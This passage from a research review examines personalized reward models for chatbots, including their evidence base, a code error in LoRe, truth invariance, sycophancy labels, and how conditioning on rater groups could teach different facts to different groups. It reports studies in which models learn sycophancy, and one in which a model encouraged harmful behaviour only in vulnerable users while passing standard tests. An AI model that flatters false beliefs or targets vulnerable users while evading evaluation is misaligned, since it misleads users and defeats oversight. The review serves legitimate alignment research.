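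The share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.34 per cent, because a conversion with a positive α_j never changes the order of two answers. If one rater scores two answers 90 and 70, and another scores them 50 and 40, they use the slider differently but agree about which answer is better.

### Removing the personal part of a reward model

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measure directly how much the personal part contributes. They keep LoRe's weighted sum of shared scores but split each user's weights in two:

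w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The term w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Weights can be negative. A penalty keeps the deviations small unless the user's choices support larger ones. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measure accuracy again.

In the sleep example, Ana's weights were 0.8 and 0.2 and Ben's were 0.2 and 0.8. The shared weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so Ana's deviations are +0.3 and −0.3. Without the deviations, the model gives both users a 44 per cent chance of picking the short answer, when the correct figures are 69 per cent for Ana and 21 per cent for Ben. If real users differed like this, removing the deviations would clearly make the model's predictions worse.

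Eldagla and colleagues fitted a personalized reward model to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. (One choice among four answers can yield three pairs.) The model reached about 67 per cent accuracy, 3 percentage points above the existing reward model it was built on. Removing each rater's deviations from the shared preferences lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.07 of a percentage point, with a spread of 0.19 points across runs, so nearly all of the gain came from preferences the raters shared.

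The penalty might have suppressed real differences, so the researchers also trained without it, but the deviations still did not help. They also did not help for raters with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting a deviation to five pairs lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 65.4 per cent, and with 50 pairs accuracy was still only 66.1 per cent. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a reward fitted to someone else.

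A method may find no personal differences because it is bad at detecting them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes. On one test split, a single shared reward predicted 52 per cent of the users' choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91 per cent. The researchers also divided PRISM's users into two groups and altered the data so that the groups had opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user, this raised accuracy from 54 per cent to 83 per cent.

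These tests show that the method can find strong differences. The weakest signal planted in PRISM was half the size of the typical difference between two answers, and real tastes may be much subtler. Eldagla and colleagues say their result does not prove individual preferences are absent. They used two datasets and one underlying reward model, and PRISM has few pairs per user. Even on artificial data, the method matched only about half of the users to their own tastes.

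The method works from embeddings that an existing reward model computes, so it may also miss some of the disagreement. Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without rater identities leave out much of what people disagree about. The planted tests can't rule this out, because in both, the researchers defined the users' tastes within those same embeddings.

Eldagla and colleagues also compared the shared part of raters' preferences with directions in the embedding space that stand for 11 named qualities. The portion that the existing reward model did not already contain lined up weakly with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not detectably with factuality. These matches depend partly on which language model wrote the example texts. Still, the result suggests that raters' shared preferences don't necessarily favor truth.

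### The error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues found a mistake in the code released with LoRe. It stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a Python list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the chosen answer every time from the brackets alone. Fixing the mistake lowered held-out accuracy from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model.

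The code also took its baseline from the wrong layer of that model, so the method's starting point was wrong. Eldagla and colleagues say they confirmed in correspondence with LoRe's developers that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies.

Bose and colleagues reported 66 per cent on Reddit summaries, which looks too low for that dataset to have contained such a giveaway. But it would be unwise to rely on their PRISM results until someone repeats the experiment with corrected code.

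### Why other studies find gains

Shenfeld and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), report successful personalization on PRISM, but they added judgements from language models simulating users, with 50 users' preferences for each prompt. A simulated user who follows a written description is probably more consistent than a person rating with a slider, and 50 judgements of the same prompt make differences between users much easier to see. The gains show that the method can learn simulated tastes, a result Eldagla and colleagues also achieved.

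*P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.21 per cent accuracy, averaged over groups of similar users, and beats the other personalized methods it was compared with. Its test set, PersonalRewardBench, contains comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which Ryan and colleagues filtered to favor questions suited to personalization. This filtering could be part of the reason Rezk and colleagues got a different result on the full PRISM test set, where a pooled model did best. Beating other personalized methods also doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the user.

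A reward model does far better with a description of what the user wants. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 judgements of creative and everyday requests from the site behind Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and wrote criteria that would favor one or the other. Criteria that matched the winning answer in one comparison often matched the losing answer in another, so there was no common standard to learn. Given the relevant criteria, the paper's reward model picked the answer that matched them 97.27 per cent of the time.

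That figure is high partly because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers. The contradictions also don't show that individuals have stable tastes, since what a person wants can change from one question to the next.

### Holding quality nearly equal

If answers differ in general quality, a reward model can score well without any information about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and one that avoided them. Human annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5.

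| Quality | Answers that fit the user | Answers that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The best result without the user's list was 75.94 per cent, from Gemini 3 Flash acting as a judge on lifestyle questions. The same model scored between 97.78 and 99.09 per cent across the three subject areas when it could see the list. Ma and colleagues gave most models no information about the user, so a score above 50 per cent reflects general quality and wishes that most people share. The remaining gap of more than 20 points is roughly what knowledge of the user could add.

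Models had trouble using a user's history to close that gap. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made standard reward models worse. First turning the history into a predicted list of what the user wants avoided that decline and often brought a small gain. In reward models the researchers fine-tuned, adding a profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

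Unlike PRISM, the benchmark creates a personal difference in every pair. It therefore tests whether a model can infer what a user wants, but provides little evidence of how often real people disagree. On average, the answer that suited the user was also slightly more accurate, so a model can do well without having to choose between pleasing the user and being right.

### When personal rewards are learnable

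In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks what a population of users must be like for a system to learn their rewards efficiently. Kang assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores, as in LoRe, and that the system must learn both the scores and the weights.

Suppose every user weights brevity and thoroughness equally. If the model overrates an answer's brevity by 1 and underrates its thoroughness by 1, the errors cancel and no user's choices will reveal them. Adding Ana's choices to the data reveals them, because her weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for thoroughness make the reward 0.6 too high. Kang's diversity condition requires users' weights to vary enough to reveal any error in the shared scores that could change which answer is best for someone. It holds whenever the weights span the space of shared scores.

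Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, a simple learner's total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This learner repeatedly refits its model and favors the answers it currently rates highest. When the condition fails, the total loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls diversity both necessary and sufficient.

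The proof also assumes a fixed set of users and a minimum gap between each user's best answer and the next best. These assumptions may be stronger than the paper suggests. An error that no user's choices can expose doesn't change any user's rewards, so it doesn't change their best answers either. With a guaranteed gap, small changes in the rewards also leave the best answers the same. The assumptions therefore seem to guarantee the diversity condition by themselves, in which case the "necessary" half of the theorem would cover no cases.

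Kang tested the theory only in simulation. In the main experiment, ten artificial users made about 40,000 choices each, while the median person in PRISM made 19 comparisons. Losses levelled off well before the end, but the result shows little about what a system can learn from a few dozen choices. Under the theorem, any consistent difference in rewards also counts as useful diversity, even if it comes from a false belief.

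### Differences between groups

A reward model that can't learn individual taste could still learn a group's errors, because a group supplies far more data than a person. Suppose members of some group pick answers that repeat a popular myth 55 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 50 per cent of the time. With 19 comparisons from one person, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, too large to detect a 5-point difference. With 19 comparisons from each of 500 members, the margin falls to about 1 point, and a reward model that takes the group as an input could learn the difference easily.

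The evidence on group differences is thin and mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings changed with where participants came from, with one model falling seven places among participants in Asia and another rising seven in Africa. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, explained how PRISM raters used the slider. Only gender had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in raters' baselines. Ryan and colleagues found that demographic details slightly helped a small model predict PRISM choices but did not help a large one.

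The planted signal in PRISM was a difference between two groups, so Eldagla and colleagues would probably have noticed a natural split of the same strength. They could easily have missed a weaker split, because their method estimates each person's deviation separately. They also used only the English part of Community Alignment, which probably removed much of the difference between countries.

None of these studies tests whether a reward model that takes a rater's group as input scores a false answer higher for the groups that believe it. Such a test would need factual questions that have known answers but that the groups answer differently. PRISM is poorly suited to this because Kirk and colleagues steered most of its conversations towards values and controversial topics.

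## Taste, truth and the cases between

To find out whether a reward model has learned a group's errors, researchers need to decide which disagreements count as errors. Taste is the part of a judgement that can differ between raters without any of them being mistaken. If Ana prefers short answers and Ben prefers long ones, they differ in taste. The belief that vaccines cause autism is an error, because it is false whoever holds it.

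Truth invariance requires the factual content of an answer to be correct and the same for every user, whatever the answer's style. A model that tells every user the Great Wall of China is visible from space is consistent but wrong. A model can also give two users accurate answers that include different facts.

Truth invariance allows answers to differ with people's circumstances, because those circumstances are part of the question. For example, an adult and a child need different doses of a drug, and only some students qualify for a Pell Grant. Truth invariance rules out an answer that changes because of what the user believes or would like to hear.

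### Three reasons to prefer a false answer

Suppose three people ask whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and each compares a false "yes" with a correct "no". Carla values truth but mistakenly believes the wall is visible, so she picks "yes". Dan doubts that it is visible but cares little about truth, and he picks "yes" because it comes with a better story. Eve is unsure, but she picks "yes" because she has already told the chatbot that the wall is visible and she likes being agreed with.

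A simple formula with invented numbers shows why their choices look the same. Let p be the probability that the rater gives to the false answer being true, and t the weight the rater puts on truth. Let s be the false answer's advantage in style and a the pleasure of being agreed with. The false answer's reward then exceeds the true one's by

t × (2p − 1) + s + a

| Rater | t | p | s | a | Picks the false answer | Picks it after seeing evidence |
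|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 73% | 14% |
| Dan | 0.5 | 10% | 1.4 | 0 | 73% | 72% |
| Eve | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 73% | 52% |

The gap is 1.0 for all three raters, so a reward model fitted to their choices learns the same thing about each. The gaps differ only in the last column, which assumes that good evidence lowers everyone's p to 5 per cent.

The learned reward misrepresents what Carla wants, because she wanted the true answer and picked the one she believed was true. Dan could be given an accurate answer with an equally good story. His gap would then be −0.4, and he would pick the false answer only 40 per cent of the time. Eve's case is harder because a correction can't give her the agreement she likes, though a kind tone might partly make up for its absence.

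Eve's liking to be agreed with isn't a mistake, so it counts as taste. Truth invariance therefore requires a model to override some tastes, those it can satisfy only by changing the facts it states.

### Inaccuracy and dishonesty

An answer is inaccurate if it is false, but it is dishonest only if the model represents the truth and states something else. If all of a model's training data repeated the Great Wall myth, the model would be inaccurate but not dishonest. A reward model can't be dishonest in this sense because it makes no statements, but its scores can train a policy to be dishonest.

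Personalization can help researchers tell whether a model gives a false answer out of ignorance. Suppose a model consistently tells Ben that the Great Wall is not visible from space and tells Eve that it is. Its answers to Ben show that it contains the correct information, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for its answers to Eve. But the model may have no settled representation of the truth and may just continue each conversation in the most likely way. Researchers would have to examine its internal representations to rule that out.

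A false sentence also isn't a lie if the model isn't speaking for itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of sycophancy, excludes text that a model writes on the user's behalf or in a fictional character's voice.

### What evidence can settle

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user's claim doesn't deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use seven labels for how well evidence supports a claim. The examples in the table are theirs, except the religious one.

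| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Contains truth but lacks an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Evidence could support it but doesn't | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Evidence on both sides, and experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
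| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith, values or a moral framework | God exists |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience or situation | My boss yelled at me today |

In their grading system, a language model labels each claim the user makes. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags replies that fail to correct a claim that needed correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error.

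Answer length is the clearest case of taste, and it gets no label because it isn't a claim. But Ana's preference for shorter answers can do harm if the system satisfies it by cutting the warning from an answer about sleeping pills.

The claim that vaccines cause autism is invalid. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply describes various theories and calls the picture "still debated", which treats an invalid claim as a contested one. A rater who believes in the link might well prefer this reply to a plain correction. A reward model trained on such preferences could then learn to favor the myth, even from answers that never state it. The opposite claim, that "vaccines are completely safe for everyone", is only partially valid, because serious side effects occur, though rarely.

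Asking whether a policy "worked" raises several questions. Suppose a city bans cars from its centre. Traffic there then falls by 20 per cent, and shop sales fall by 5 per cent. Two residents can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the ban worked, because one cares most about clean air and the other owns a shop. That disagreement is about values, and a model can accommodate both sides. But a resident who denies that traffic fell is mistaken. Experts may disagree about whether the ban caused the drop in sales. A single label for the whole question would hide these differences, so each claim needs its own label.

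For religious and value-based claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the model to engage respectfully without validating or challenging them. This works for "God exists", but that claim doesn't fit the definition of taste, since believers and atheists can't both be right. It is better described as a factual disagreement that no available evidence settles. A model can still tell every user the same thing about what a religion teaches. A claim also doesn't belong in this category just because a religious person makes it. "The Earth is 6,000 years old" is false, whatever the reason for believing it.

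A user who reports pain has evidence that the model lacks. By default, the study treats unverifiable claims like this one as "grounded", meaning they seem to arise from something real. It reserves the alternative, "distorted", for claims with features that would concern a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are plotting against the user. A claim isn't considered distorted merely because it is unusual or hard to prove.

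But explanations of the pain can be tested against evidence. In another of the study's examples, a user feels that something is wrong and concludes that the five doctors who found nothing are incompetent or hiding something. One reply encourages the user to find a doctor who listens. Another points out that five doctors agreeing independently is a lot of agreement. The researchers considered both replies acceptable, though the first was a borderline case. This leaves some room for taste in how directly a model challenges someone.

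None of the seven labels fits a forecast well, because nobody can check it yet. Present evidence can still support one probability better than another. Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 days that look like today. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance each time has an average squared error of 0.21. One who gives 60 per cent, to please users who feel sure of rain, has an average squared error of 0.30. A model should therefore give every user the same probability and let each decide whether to carry an umbrella. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "certainty matching" when a reply expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants, to match how sure the user seems.

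People who apply these definitions still disagree. Three of the researchers judged whether 299 replies contained inappropriate agreement, then discussed the conflicting cases. They remained split on 28 of the 297 replies that all three had marked yes or no. The automated grader matched the majority on 275 of the 299, and in the other 24 cases it flagged a reply that most of the researchers accepted. Training a model on those flags would probably push it to challenge users too often.

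The system also rates how open each user seems to correction, scoring users low if they are defensive or show that they want validation. This would help identify people like Eve, although a defensive person can also be sincerely mistaken.

### Accurate answers that select different facts

Suppose a screening test cuts deaths from a cancer from 5 in 1,000 people to 4 in 1,000. One could accurately say that the test reduces deaths from this cancer by 20 percent, or that it saves one person in 1,000 from dying of it. If one group of raters likes screening and another distrusts it, a reward model given each rater's group could favor the first wording for supporters and the second for skeptics. Both groups would read accurate statements but come away with different ideas of how well the test works.

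The validity labels can't settle this case because they grade the user's claims, and here the user may only have asked a question. The closest category in the Meta study is omission, which lies between a neutral reply and implicit validation on the seven-step scale. A reply falls into this category if it leaves out relevant concerns because raising them would be uncomfortable, but it is hard to establish why a language model left something out.

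An alternative is to show each group the other group's answer. If that changes what readers believe about the question they asked, the selection changed the factual content. Supporters of screening who learn that it benefits one person in 1,000 may well revise their view of the test. A student from a high-income family who reads about the Pell Grant learns something new, but it doesn't affect how that student will pay for college, so leaving it out was a matter of relevance.

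Almost any change of order or emphasis will shift some reader's beliefs a little, so a developer would have to decide how large a shift to allow. Giving everyone both figures solves the screening case, but it makes the answer longer, and Ana will like it less.

### When honesty is one user's preference

UltraFeedback-P, a standard test set for personalization, treats honesty as a matter of taste. It adapts a dataset from an earlier paper. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) built that dataset from 63,967 instructions. Four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

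Poddar and colleagues used these scores to simulate users. In the two-user version, one user always picks the answer with the higher helpfulness score and the other picks the one with the higher honesty score. The researchers removed pairs on which the users agreed or had no preference. In the four-user version, each user follows one of the four scores, and the researchers removed only the pairs on which all four users agreed.

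They compared a pooled reward model with VPL, their method of inferring a user vector from past choices.

| Language model and test set | Pooled accuracy (%) | VPL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two users | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), two users | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2, four users | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The pooled model's result in the two-user version follows from how the researchers built the data. The users disagree about every remaining pair, so any model that can't tell who is choosing will be right for one user and wrong for the other. If both users judge every pair, the model's accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, whatever it has learned.

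A reward model that ranks the more honest answer first for everyone would also score 50 per cent, because it would be right every time for the user who prefers honesty and wrong every time for the user who prefers helpfulness. To do better, a model has to score the less honest answer higher for the user who prefers helpfulness. The test set therefore penalizes a model for treating honesty as a requirement for everyone.

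The filter discards every pair in which one answer is both more helpful and more honest, which makes the conflict between the two qualities look sharper than it is. Cui and colleagues found that the GPT models scored best on all four qualities and that larger models generally scored higher, which suggests that helpfulness and honesty usually rise together. The two users disagree on every remaining pair, so a reward model could fit them perfectly by learning one score and reversing its sign for the other user.

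How much this matters depends on what "honesty" means. Cui and colleagues use the word for knowing what one doesn't know and expressing that uncertainty. They score truthfulness separately, and their description of helpfulness includes giving correct answers, so the helpfulness user isn't asking for falsehoods. In a typical conflict, one answer to the sleep question might offer a full and confident plan, while a less detailed answer admits that the evidence for one remedy is weak. The helpfulness user picks the confident plan. A reward model that learns this choice may train the policy to stop telling similar users when evidence is weak, which is a calibration failure even if every statement is true.

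The four-user version raises a more serious problem because it treats truthfulness as the preference of one user in four. When the truthfulness score conflicts with another user's score, a reward model predicts that other user's preference correctly only if it scores the less truthful answer higher.

The design has a reasonable defence. Poddar and colleagues wanted to test whether a reward model can tell conflicting objectives apart, and they say that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale. Pairs on which everyone agrees don't help test this, and they can hide a failure on the other pairs, as they did in Pets. The names of the objectives don't matter for this test, which would work just as well if one user preferred short answers and the other preferred formal ones.

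That defence is sound if people read the accuracy as a measure of how well the method identifies users, but not if they read a higher score as better personalization or use the resulting reward model to train a chatbot. Researchers could easily build a safer test set from the same data if they defined the simulated users by their preferences for traits such as length and formality, and kept only pairs with equal scores for truthfulness and honesty.

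### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new subsection explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. These passages let a user's history change how a model interprets a request, but they don't obviously allow the model to give different users different facts.

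The February 2025 version was more explicit. According to the website techyes, it required ChatGPT to give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question. This rule covers wording rather than identity, but the two overlap because people often reveal their beliefs in how they ask.

In its current Spec, OpenAI also warns against optimizing for immediate approval, in a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, without treating that prediction as a decision the user has already made. A model following this guidance would offer Carla the evidence about the Great Wall instead of repeating the answer she would have picked without it.

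Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A developer can easily test whether a model follows a rule about giving the same factual answer by asking a question in many ways and comparing the replies. To test a model against a description of good character, the developer first has to work out what the description implies for a particular case.

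OpenAI's rules do allow users some control. Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rules against lying and sycophancy were both "user-level" in the February 2025 version. In the current version, users can still explicitly override user-level principles. Someone might reasonably override a rule against lying to play a game of bluff. But Eve didn't override any rule by picking the answer that agreed with her, and a reward model that infers such permission from her choices goes beyond what she asked for.

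## Why conditioning on raters could teach different facts to different groups

A reward model that takes the rater's group as input could lead a chatbot to tell different groups different facts. This can happen only if the groups disagree about some factual claims, their ratings reflect the disagreement, the reward model learns it, and training carries it into the chatbot's answers. There is a reasonable objection to each of these four steps.

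### Two groups and one question

Suppose raters compare a true answer and a false answer to the same question. Group A, 60 per cent of the raters, picks the true answer 90 per cent of the time. Group B, the other 40 per cent, picks it 30 per cent of the time. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and the weight β on the KL penalty is 0.5.

In the pooled data, the true answer wins 66 per cent of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), so its reward is log(66/34), or 0.66, higher than the false answer's. Training multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(0.66 / 0.5) = (66/34)², or about 3.8. The policy then gives everyone the true answer 79 per cent of the time.

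A rater-conditioned reward model fits each group's choices separately. For group A, the odds of the true answer become (90/10)², or 81 to 1. For group B, they become (30/70)², or about 0.18 to 1. The table also shows the results if group B makes up 70 per cent of raters. Its figures assume that users divide between the groups in the same proportions as raters.

| Group B's share | Reward model | True answers for A (%) | True answers for B (%) | True answers overall (%) |
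|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Pooled | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 40% | Conditioned | 98.8 | 15.5 | 65.5 |
| 70% | Pooled | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 70% | Conditioned | 98.8 | 15.5 | 40.5 |

Pooling raters' judgments corrects a mistaken minority when most raters are right, and conditioning on the rater removes that correction. But if most raters are wrong, pooling spreads their mistake to everyone, so protecting the accurate minority is a real argument for conditioning, separate from any differences in taste.

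Conditioning still produces fewer true answers overall in both cases. At these choice rates, pooling produces more true answers on average until group B makes up about 92 per cent of raters. A weaker KL penalty widens the gap between the groups. With β at 0.1 and group B at 40 per cent of raters, the pooled policy gives the true answer 99.9 per cent of the time, while the conditioned policy gives group B the true answer 0.02 per cent of the time.

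### Groups that disagree about facts

Real groups differ on some factual claims. In May 2026 the health research organization KFF (2026) asked 2,480 US adults about four false vaccine claims. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, 57 per cent said it was probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 30 per cent of parents who had kept their children up to date. The difference remained after KFF controlled for age, education and party.

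Factual beliefs also differ by party. In September 2025, President Trump warned pregnant women against acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, because of a supposed link to autism that no research has shown to be causal. KFF polled voters the next day. According to NHPR's *59% of Americans disapprove of RFK Jr.'s moves as health secretary* (2025), 59 per cent of Democrats called the claim definitely false, while 56 per cent of Republicans called it definitely or probably true.

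For each myth in the vaccine poll, however, fewer than one adult in ten was certain it was true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false". The gap between real groups may therefore be much smaller than 90 against 30 per cent.

The poll's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. They imply that about 22 per cent of parents had skipped or delayed a vaccine. If parents pick the answer they lean towards, β is 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, pooling would give all parents the true answer about the autism claim 76 per cent of the time. Conditioning would raise this to 84 per cent for parents who had kept up to date and lower it to 36 per cent for those who had not. The parents with most to gain from a correction would therefore usually hear the myth, even though the two groups differ only mildly.

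The main objection is that some people tell pollsters what flatters their side rather than what they believe. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, tested this around the 2024 US election by asking people about future inflation. Paying them for accuracy shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 70 per cent. Inflation forecasts are not settled facts, though, and *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of the research, concludes that the evidence of insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited and ambiguous.

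A reward model learns from the answers raters choose, so it can learn an error even from raters who privately know better. People who rate chatbot answers usually earn nothing extra for being right, like survey respondents on a flat fee. Whether raters are sincere matters more for the remedy, because paying them for accuracy could shrink a gap that comes from choosing answers to support their side, but would do less about sincere mistakes.

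### Ratings that carry the disagreement

A false belief affects the training data only if it changes which answer the rater picks. As the cases of Carla, Dan and Eve showed, raters can also pick a false answer for its style or because it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that belief matters most when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. Someone who asks why vaccines cause autism probably believes that they do, and will tend to prefer an answer that repeats the claim. A separate rater is less likely to share the mistake.

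They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. If it is right, it is especially a problem for personalization, because the most natural source of data about a user's preferences is that user's reactions to answers in their own conversations. PRISM was collected this way. A developer who uses independent raters to avoid the problem no longer learns what the user likes.

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, describes how a model can learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing if raters reward affirmation. A frightened user may rate a comforting reply highly because it is kind, and training may then favor replies that also confirm the fear. The paper relies on news reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' delusions, which aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

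On the other hand, comparing answers may correct some raters, because they see the myth next to a clear explanation of why it is false. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who received personalized replies from a chatbot moved towards accuracy by an average of 0.35 on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 in a control group. Many of KFF's respondents were unsure, so a good correction might persuade a fair number of them, but it would do little for raters like Dan, who prefer the better story.

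### What the reward model can pick up

In the two-group example, the lowest average loss a reward model can reach on these comparisons is 0.64 if it pools the raters and 0.44 if it takes the rater's group as an input. Training favors learning any difference between the groups that lowers the loss, whether in taste or in factual beliefs.

But few comparisons depend on a disputed fact. If one in a hundred does, learning the difference lowers the average loss over the dataset by only 0.002. A model with a handful of shared scores, or with a penalty on personal deviations, could easily fail to learn it for so small a gain. Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal part of their reward model added almost nothing even on ordinary preferences.

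A larger test with real users supports the same conclusion. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they first rated answers. Each participant talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the unmodified model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on the old PRISM ratings by direct preference optimization, one on everyone's pooled choices and one with a separate vector for each user.

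After seeing one answer from each version, participants picked the personalized fine-tuned model 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 per cent, the unmodified model 22.0 per cent, and the one with a description in its prompt 17.7 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the personalized model about 1.5 points above the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group of people, and tailoring the model to the individual added little.

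A small average gain doesn't rule out large differences on a few topics. Two models could be equally pleasant to talk to and still give opposite answers about vaccines, and the experiment was not designed to detect that.

Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalized, because people who want different things ask different questions. Questions can also reveal factual beliefs, as in "Why do doctors hide the link between vaccines and autism?" Shapira and colleagues point out that raters on both sides of a topic can favor answers that agree with them. A pooled reward model can then learn to reward agreement with either side, without any information about the rater beyond the question. Conditioning matters most for neutral questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?", where the model could infer which answer the user hopes to hear only from the user's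 group or history.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest demonstration that training can single out a small group. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. In one version, 2 per cent of the users approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

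The trained model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable and to treat the rest appropriately. It did this even when the notes did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they contained nothing that would trigger the learned behavior.

So even a small group can affect what the model learns if its preferences are strong and the model can recognize its members. But Williams and colleagues built those preferences into their simulation, and the harm was bad advice, not false statements of fact. The experiment shows how training responds to such a pattern, but it didn't test whether real ratings contain one.

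Williams and colleagues also explain that ordinary training with paid raters is safer because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Giving both the reward model and the policy information about the rater removes that protection.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when optimizing a reward makes a model agree more often with a false belief. Take one question in which the user expresses such a belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among the correcting ones. If training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers changes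 by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is strong, so that optimization is light, exp(reward / β) is close to 1 + reward / β, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This is the mean-gap condition.

In the two-group example, conditioning reverses which answer the reward favours for group B. The pooled reward puts the false answer 0.66 below the true one, so training makes the false answer rarer. The conditioned reward for group B puts it log(70/30), or 0.85, above the true one. With the true answer's reward set to 0, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 5.4, and by the formula, the false answer rises 34.5 points, from 50 per cent to 84.5 per cent.

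Shapira and colleagues' proof considers one prompt at a time, and a prompt can include the whole conversation so far. The proof still holds if the prompt also includes the rater's group, although Shapira and colleagues don't study rater-conditioned reward models.

Under heavier optimization, a few extreme rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while one in ten correcting answers has a reward of 4 and the rest have 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.4. If the policy starts out agreeing half the time, light optimization with β at 5 raises agreement slightly, to 52 per cent. Heavier optimization with β at 0.5 lowers it to 2 per cent, because the policy concentrates on the few high-reward corrections. Strong optimization can also increase agreement when correcting answers have the higher average, so a developer who finds no harmful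 gap in the averages can't assume that it is safe.

Best-of-N sampling similarly increases agreement when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, and a larger N puts more weight on the very highest scores.

### Where the gap comes from

The paper then traces the gap to raters, whose choices affect its sign only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean gap is positive exactly when the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer are positive on average across these pairs.

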